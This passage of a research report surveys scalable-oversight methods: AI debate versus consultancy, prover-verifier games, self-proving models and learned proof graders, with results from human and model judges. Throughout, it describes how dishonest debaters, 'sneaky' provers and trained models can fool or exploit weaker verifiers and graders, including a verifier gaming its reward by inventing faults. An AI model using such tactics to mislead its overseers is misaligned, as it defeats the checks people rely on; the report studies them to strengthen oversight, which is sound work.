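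In principle, Alice could spread any error across many sub-claims by rewriting her argument as a polynomial, as in a probabilistically checkable proof. Irving notes that this doesn't solve the problem, because Alice also has to know the answers to all the sub-claims. A model can know whether a clause is fair without knowing the value of an enormous polynomial at a random point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest another solution for mathematical sub-claims, which debaters could prove in Lean while using prover-estimator debate for the rest. The length of the Riemann Hypothesis proof doesn't matter, for example, because a program checks every line. Arguments remain difficult if they are long, need every step to be correct and depend on human judgement, like the contract with 10,000 passages. An engineer's case that a bridge is safe may be another example if it relies on hundreds of judgements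 about materials, loads and maintenance.

Barnes praised the 2025 paper's technical work but thought it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and the new protocol doesn't solve her original examples. Irving agreed with her. The later correction allows errors to grow somewhat from level to level, which the definition she was discussing did not, but the protocol still can't handle long deductions.

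Barnes also sees two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be harder to construct than her recipe suggests, and the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics when they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But a model may have learned things that it can't support with such evidence. She mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without being shown any translations.

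How often honest debaters can find stable arguments is an empirical question. Jacob Pfau of AISI has suggested testing it with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would naturally choose. Pfau admits it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

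## Do real judges decide better when two systems argue?

The proofs about debate assume a judge who decides the last step correctly. Researchers test how real judges do by using people and weaker models as judges on questions whose answers the researchers already know. The judge lacks some information or skill that the debaters have. For example, the debaters may have read a long story that the judge hasn't seen. One debater argues for the right answer to a question about the story, the other for a wrong one, and the judge picks between them.

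The judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. One baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before the same judge. The other is the judge's accuracy with no help. If debate beats consultancy but not the unaided judge, the overseer could do just as well without the models.

### Who chooses the consultant's answer?

In many experiments, the researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. A judge who believes everything this consultant says will be right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. If the consultant instead argued for the answer it thought was right, and it was right 80% of the time, the same judge would also be right 80% of the time. A debate that brings the judge to 70% would therefore look better than the first kind of consultant but worse than the second.

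In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The older version, which assigns the consultant an answer, still measures how well a judge resists a lying adviser. But an overseer deciding whether to pay for a second model should compare debate with the adviser it would otherwise have, and few people would use an adviser that defends the wrong answer half the time.

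### When the judge can't see the evidence

In the first tests, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about long passages.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' mistakes in the consultancies came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. This is harder to do in a debate, because an opponent can quote the sentence that was left out.

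In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, both human and model. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further, although critics had worried that persuasive models would mostly get better at defending lies.

However, the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that some of the earlier gains came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from helping the judge check an answer. Finding evidence still helps an overseer who has no time to read hundreds of pages of company records. It helps much less with a short program that the overseer can read in full but doesn't understand.

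Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this second situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone. It could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

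### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In their debate setup, one model, the proposer, writes an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model reads the problem, the answer and two rounds of argument, then judges whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy setup, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. Consultancy is a fair baseline because neither setup forces a model to defend an answer it would otherwise reject.

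They used 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

They measured the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but useless. Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. The score for right answers combines the share of right answers that the judge approves with the share of its approvals that are correct. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way from its rejections. The judge that approves everything gets 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which averages to 0.43.

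The table shows how much debate added to the score, in hundredths. The third column gives the share of problems each model can solve alone.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
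| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. Elasky and colleagues interpret the last two results as ruling out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points, because the experiment could have missed smaller ones.

On the first three pairings, debate lowered the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, approving fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones. A critic can also help a judge that is too suspicious. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answers, it tended to reject right ones. Adding the critic's opening verdict raised its approval of right answers by 33 points.

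Nearly all of the benefit came from that opening verdict. On the three pairings where debate helped, removing the later speeches didn't measurably change the scores, and the judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Extra text didn't explain the gain. On the two Qwen pairings, Elasky and colleagues tried a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. This had no clear effect on the stronger judge and lowered the weaker judge's score by 5.6 points.

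Rebuttals may have added nothing because the objections in these tasks are so short. A wrong program fails on some input, so the critic only has to name that input and the judge can work through it. In a dispute about a trillion-step computation, however, the first objection only begins the search for the faulty step. The result is a good reason to leave out rebuttals when checking short programs, but it is weak evidence about whether they help in longer arguments.

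### When is a critic useful?

According to Elasky and colleagues, the three successful pairings met two conditions that the other two did not.

First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. To test this, the critic's verdicts were compared with those of a judge that saw only the problem and the answer. On the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge. On the weaker Qwen pairing, it was only 0.7 points better, so the judge had almost nothing to gain by listening to it.

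Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, the judges had done so in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. After the critic spoke, this judge usually summarised the two opinions and picked one.

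Whether debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them didn't predict whether debate worked. All of them were better at checking, solving 61% to 74% of the problems but correctly judging 76% to 91% of answers, yet debate failed in two of the five pairings. This is because a debater that checks better than it solves may still check no better than the judge.

Elasky and colleagues call their rule a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairings. The two conditions always held together or failed together, so we can't tell from these data whether either alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and two of the three were on puzzles that the judges found much harder than the programming problems. General ability might therefore explain part of the pattern.

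They recommend measuring both conditions before relying on debate. This is sensible, but the first measurement requires tasks with known answers, such as old contracts whose faults have since been found. The critic may do worse on new tasks.

### How much of the gain came from a weak baseline?

The size of the gain from debate depends heavily on how well the judge does without a critic. The original instructions for the code tasks told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the first Qwen pairing, the judge's score rose from 69 to 77 in consultancy but barely changed in debate, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

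They also replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The gain was 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 with the simpler ones, which is not statistically significant. The score in debate stayed between 83 and 85 in all four combinations of judge and instructions. The smaller judge with a critic did at least as well as the larger judge without one, which scored 81 or 82. So a critic helps a lot when the overseer has only a weak judge, but very little when the judge is as good as the debaters.

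The simpler instructions don't work well for every model. The gpt-oss judge scored lower with them in every condition, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a format the software couldn't read.

A faulty answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the answers marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues blame the tasks, because their automated review flagged problems in 646 of them. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the start and end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge approved them, which counted as the judge's error.

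### Debate with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments with 507 human judgments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that the government paid for research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable.

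Each participant chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the consultancy condition, the participant questioned a single copy of Opus that defended an assigned statement.

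The table shows the share of correct choices before and after. The value *p*, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a result at least this strong if the protocol had no effect.

| Protocol | Number | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
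| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, by people who would then discuss it in groups | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Majority vote of three people after debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

The *p*-value in the second row compares the final score with guessing, because the questions before and after were different. The voting rows do not use separate participants, because Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate.

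The group in the first row started with unusually low accuracy, which left more room for improvement, so it helps to look at who changed their minds. In debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one (35%), but only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it (11%). In consultancy, people switched at about the same rate whether they started with the wrong answer (41%) or the right one (44%).

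That is what one would expect from a persuasive consultant with a randomly assigned side. The experiment gives good evidence that people can learn from a debate, but it doesn't show that debate beats a consultant that chooses its own answer. The evidence that debate beats even the assigned consultant is mixed. By a rough calculation from the totals, the difference in final scores could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.25), while the difference in how much the scores changed is less likely to be chance (*p* ≈ 0.03, without correction for repeated tests).

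Average confidence also rose in both conditions, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 57 to 73 in consultancy and from 58 to 68 in debate. An overseer who chose a protocol by how confident people felt afterwards would wrongly choose consultancy, which did not improve accuracy.

After a debate, judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Among judgments with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments in the same pool. An overseer could act only on these high-confidence judgments and send the rest elsewhere, but only 28% of judgments were in this group. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

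Even after a debate, people in the main condition were wrong 42% of the time. Some of their errors may have little to do with the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of 369 people, features of presentation unrelated to correctness shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

### Debate with model judges

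Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to models. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of these judges started with far higher accuracy than the human participants, and debate had mixed effects:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
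| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The accuracy of Gemma, one of the smallest models, fell from nearly three-quarters to roughly chance. It seems to have picked whichever answer sounded convincing, even when it would have been right without the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% with a consultant.

In other runs, the researchers prompted half of the judges with a false belief about the subject and half with a true one. Debate then made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly more accurate, with Gemini rising from 50% to 60%. But it tended to entrench the beliefs given to Claude Sonnet 4. Copies with a true belief became slightly more accurate, while the accuracy of copies with a false one fell from 13% to 8%.

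These last results are hard to interpret. The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to give it up if the debate offered strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief might have been unpersuaded or just following the first instruction.

Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not reliably better than panels of three, and making three copies agree on a verdict reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies of the same model share most of their weaknesses. In panels of seven that mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed judges also had different demographic profiles in their prompts, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models alone.

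### When the overseen system pulls ahead

An overseer also needs to know what happens as the system it oversees becomes more capable. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) using Elo ratings, the same ratings used in chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player has about ten wins for every loss.

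In one study, overseers faced stronger systems in four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. In every game, the overseer succeeded less often as the gap in capability grew. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap. However, each oversight protocol was tested in a different game, so its success rate also depends on how hard that game is for the overseer.

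Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which each system in a chain oversees a somewhat stronger one. Smaller gaps between systems make each link more reliable, but they require a longer chain, with more links that can fail. If each link held 90% of the time and failures were independent, a chain of five links would hold only 59% of the time.

### One person questioning one model

Most people who use an AI system have only one model to question. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues worked out when questioning one model can be enough, by treating the conversation as an interactive proof whose verifier sometimes makes mistakes. The person repeatedly asks for a detail and checks it. They reject the claim at the first failed check, and accept it once the evidence from passed checks reaches a threshold set in advance.

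If the person carries out a check correctly with probability at least *c*, and a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, then a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

In their example, a person uses Freivalds' method to check a matrix product, so *q* = 1/2. If *c* is about 0.99, a false product passes one check at most 50.4% of the time and all five checks at most 3.3% of the time. A true product must also pass all five checks. If the model also gives a usable reply 99% of the time, the person accepts a true product at least 91% of the time.

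The person could instead multiply the matrices directly. This exposes every false product if done correctly, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the person makes a mistake about 6% of the time. If the overseer can tolerate at most a 5% risk of accepting a false product, the five small checks meet that limit but direct multiplication does not. This result depends on how tiring they assume each task is. When they halve the assumed mental load of the multiplication, it meets the limit too.

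More checks are not always better either. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and violates one. Checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of landing on the violation. Someone who gets 99% of checks right would need 60 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting the schedule to 5%. If a single mistake leads to rejection, they would also reject a perfect schedule about 45% of the time. Checking each of the 20 requirements once would be much quicker and would catch the violation 99% of the time.

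No people took part in this research, so the values of *c* are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second model acted as the verifier on difficult exam questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

Differences in what the judges lacked explain much of the disagreement. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't see the passage, so anything the debaters quoted was new to them. Carro and colleagues' human judges knew little about the subjects, so they also had a lot to learn from the debate. Their model judges had probably seen the underlying facts in training, so the debate could teach them little and might persuade them of something false.

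The judge also has to be able to use the debaters' arguments. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles but could check a specific objection, and it gained 14 points from debate. Gemma and the smallest Qwen judge probably had plenty to learn too, but debate made Gemma much worse and didn't help the Qwen judge. Similarly, debate did badly in Kenton and colleagues' results when the judge was either much less capable than the debaters or equally capable. Debate works best when the judge couldn't have found the flaw alone but can recognise it once someone points it out.

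The rest comes largely from the baseline and the rules of the debate. Debate looks better when the comparison is a consultant who was assigned an answer to defend, or a judge who works without a critic and gets an instruction that happens to hurt performance. Results also depend on whether the critic has to object. One side always defended a falsehood in Carro and colleagues' debates, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct answer. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time with the same judges and questions, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

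### How close are these debates to the ones with proofs?

None of the experimental debates has a soundness guarantee. Their results are averages over debaters that were following a prompt, and a debater that had learned the particular judge's weaknesses might mislead that judge much more.

The format is different too. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment read up to 600 words of argument, couldn't cross-examine the debaters, and decided the whole question instead of one small step. Their 42% error rate therefore doesn't estimate how often people would misjudge a single step, which could be much easier.

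Judging a single step could also be harder than it sounds, especially for someone who can't see how the step fits into the argument. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which William Saunders and others showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable. To apply the theory to people, researchers would need to measure how often judges are wrong about a single step when a dishonest debater has chosen which step they see.

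## What changes when provers and verifiers are trained models?

The theorems about interactive proofs and debate describe what the best possible strategies can achieve. A developer has to reach those strategies through training, which gradually adjusts a model towards behaviour that has earned reward. A proof that an honest debater can win doesn't show that training will produce a model that does. If the model never tries an honest argument that would win, training can't reinforce it, and the model may settle on a dishonest strategy instead.

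If the verifier is also a trained model, its soundness isn't guaranteed. Suppose a network grades written proofs and accepts only one in 10,000 of the false ones in a test set. A prover that writes 30,000 false proofs of the same kind and submits the one with the highest grade has about a 95% chance of getting it accepted. A prover that trains against the grader can do better, because it learns what the grader overlooks. Freivalds' method doesn't have this weakness, because its error bound holds for every false matrix product.

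### Who should commit first?

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns the interactive proof into a game between two neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. Their rewards therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

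The order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies matters a great deal. If the prover chooses first and the verifier then adapts, the prover does best by revealing nothing, because any pattern in its messages that depends on the truth would help the verifier recognise false claims. If both choose at the same time, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring the prover and the prover having no reason to send anything useful.

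If the verifier commits first, before it knows which question will come up, it has to prepare for the most persuasive lie. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided such a protocol is available to the players. Hammond and Adam-Day later showed that this result can fail without the narrow restrictions its proof depends on, such as a prover that never acts at random.

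In one of Anil and colleagues' experiments, a 10×10 image of red and blue pixels contained a single plus sign, and the verifier had to determine whether it was blue. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover for a position to check. The trained prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier learned to reject it.

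High accuracy during training is weak evidence of soundness, because the verifier may only have learned to recognise a pattern in this prover's false messages. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept optimising against it, first by training the prover further and then by adjusting the messages directly. The frozen verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. This is a good test, but it can't rule out convincing false messages that are hard to find.

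### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried the game on language models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

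The team then trained one model to play two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier. The verifier was a much smaller model, which in the main experiment had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round went as follows:

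1. The verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and learned to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover trained against this verifier in both roles.
3. Both models went back to their original weights, and the new solutions joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. After the initial round, separately trained attackers found no successful attack within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three types of attack until the fourth round.

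Training became unstable with even smaller verifiers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. So an overseer can't assume that the largest available verifier is the best one for this kind of training.

The contractors played no part in the training, yet they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. If that finding is right, the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model better at fooling people.

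Training the helpful prover to write clearly made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Training the prover this way also requires problems with known answers, and it counts a solution as correct whenever the final answer is right. A prover could therefore be rewarded for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning, as long as the verifier didn't reject the solution.

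Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for accuracy alone, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
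| One prover, trained much as in the 2024 experiment | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy. It also kept the solver's mistakes, which made up 43% of the answers. To stop the translator from making these mistakes persuasive, Kim and Lee penalised it in training when the verifier gave a wrong answer an above-average score.

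The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit because the single prover had to write its solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have lowered its accuracy. They also used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these experiments, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't reply, so at best the verifier learns to check a certificate. Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers that could question the prover over several rounds. They compared this with a single message, debate, and questioning two provers that couldn't communicate with each other.

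In the simpler test, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes each were the same apart from the names of their nodes. Verifiers that questioned one prover became almost perfect at recognising matching pairs, while the other protocols brought no improvement.

Hammond and Adam-Day explain this by a simple strategy in which the verifier picks a random node in one network and asks the prover for the matching node in the other. A verifier that can't ask questions can't use this strategy, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. In theory, a verifier can settle more problems by questioning two provers than by questioning one, but a trained verifier gains that advantage only if training finds the right questions.

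The other test was closer to the example of the 10,000-line program from the start of this report. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program matched its English description. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. In each of eight rounds, the models held many conversations and then trained on the ones where the verifier reached the right verdict.

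Verifiers did better under every protocol than a verifier trained alone. Questioning one or two provers helped most, improving accuracy by about 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Verifiers that questioned two provers had the fewest such cases. This test is more demanding than average accuracy but still far from soundness, because it covers only the provers that training produced.

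The training method mattered about as much as the protocol. The debate verifier and the verifier without a prover both rejected too many programs at first. Since the models trained only on conversations with correct verdicts, most of the verdicts they learned from were rejections, and they became even more likely to reject programs.

Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing some of the verdicts with the true answer. This made the verifier without a prover much more accurate but changed the average accuracy of the other protocols little. Much of the original gain from having a prover must therefore have come from comparing it with a badly trained baseline. The fix also reduced the number of consistent failures for every protocol, especially debate.

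Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that the games train a powerful model, at least in part, to mislead a weaker one, and that the powerful model might learn to manipulate people as well.

### A verifier that doesn't learn

The verifier can also stay an ordinary program while only the prover learns. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model trained this way a self-proving model. The model gives an answer, then uses an interactive proof that people designed beforehand to convince the fixed verifier that the answer is right.

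One experiment used this approach to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. A standard proof gives two multipliers along with the answer, here 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger. A wrong answer would fail this check whatever multipliers came with it.

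Amit and colleagues prove two guarantees. Soundness holds for every input and every model because it depends only on the verifier. Completeness holds only on average, meaning that with high probability the model answers a random input correctly and proves its answer. A model that succeeds on 95% of typical inputs might have all its failures on the kind of input a particular user needs, but the user will find out because the verifier rejects those answers.

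Lecture slides from MIT describe two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it tries to prove its own answers and earns a reward when the verifier accepts. This reward can't teach the model a reliable way to cheat if the verifier is a correct program with unpredictable random challenges, but it could teach the model to exploit the mistakes of a learned verifier. Amit and colleagues proved that their general training method converges under certain assumptions.

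As Zhang and colleagues point out, a verifier checks a self-proving model's answers each time someone uses the model, whereas prover-verifier games use the verifier mainly during training. But somebody has to design a proof system for each task, which is possible for common divisors and matrix products but not for the fairness of a contract. A fixed program used as a verifier, such as the Lean kernel, can also have bugs that a model learns to exploit.

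### Grading proofs written in words

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which no simple program can check. DeepSeek trained a language model, the verifier, to check them (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. For each prediction, it earned a reward of one minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

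This reward let the verifier get full marks on a proof that deserved 0 by predicting 0 and inventing a fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores remained just as accurate. However, the meta-verifier gave these ratings, so the rise may partly reflect critiques that had become better at earning high ratings from it without identifying faults more accurately.

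The proof writer then trained on the verifier's scores. It also had to grade its own proofs, because it tended to rate them correct even when the verifier could easily find a fault. Proofs accounted for 76% of its reward and honest self-assessment for the other 24%.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling too. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every fault they reported. A proof got a low score if enough of the critiques giving it that score held up, and a score of 1 if none of the reported faults did. Shao and colleagues discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. The last two rounds of training used no human labels. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

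For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It revised the best proofs up to 16 times, or until one passed all 64 critiques. Mathematicians then graded the results:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

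DeepSeek's system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, while the best human participant got 90. The system also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in another comparison, but that result is much weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded all the proofs, including those from the model trained to satisfy it.

Repeated critiques help with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each critique has a 10% chance of finding a certain fault, all 64 miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects that kind of fault, 64 critiques are no better than one. Training makes the remaining faults more likely to be of this kind, because the prover learns to avoid only the mistakes that the verifier catches. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the final verifier accepts a flawed proof, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

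The scores are also a year old, and AI systems have since moved from competition problems to research. Checking matters more there, because there is no answer key and few people can grade the proofs. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts over a sign error, so even a simple mistake can get past whatever checks a company runs before release.

### Winning every debate with the wrong answer

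The theory of debate usually assumes that both debaters know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies debaters that have to learn this from experience. In each round, the Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer, the Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters whether the answer was right.

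In one of their examples, the same question comes up every day and the Proposer can use one of two arguments. The judge reaches the right verdict if the Proposer uses the strong one, whatever the Responder says, but follows the Responder if the Proposer uses the weak one. At first, the debaters don't know the right answer or which argument is strong.

A sensible Proposer picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while it is winning, and tries a new combination after a loss. On average, it loses at most 1.5 debates. But if the Responder always concedes, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument wins every debate and never changes either. The Proposer starts this way with probability 1/4, so over 1,000 days it gives an average of at least 250 wrong answers, even though it rarely loses.

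A Responder that tries to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to avoid conceding, even though conceding looks like a mistake. In the worst case, the Proposer always gives the right answer with the strong argument, and the Responder loses every debate whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses the Responder could have avoided, which they call its regret. A Responder that minimises regret always objects to the weak argument, and the expected total number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

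### When cooperation works better

Regret doesn't solve the problem in general. In another example, the debaters know that the right answer to almost every question is no. But only one of the Proposer's two arguments is strong, and which one changes unpredictably from question to question. Even an honest Proposer then loses about half its debates against a good opponent. So a Proposer can achieve the best possible guarantee on lost debates and still give wrong answers half the time in the worst case.

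Two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake on the same questions. They answer "no" whenever they know "no" is correct, and use the judge's verdict to learn the answer to the one question they are unsure about.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that developers should look more closely at training agents to cooperate. This is worth exploring, but they assume that cooperating debaters try to give correct answers. A developer can't directly reward correct answers, because nobody knows which ones are correct. Competition was meant to give an untrusted model an incentive to be honest, and the examples don't show how to create that incentive without competition.

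### How much harm do wrong verdicts do?

Lechner and colleagues write *d* for the number of mistakes that the best deterministic, cooperating debaters make in the worst case when every verdict is correct by the judge's own rules. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, there are problems on which any debaters make on the order of *dk* mistakes. Roughly, a wrong verdict can make the debaters rule out the truth and start again, making up to *d* new mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average.

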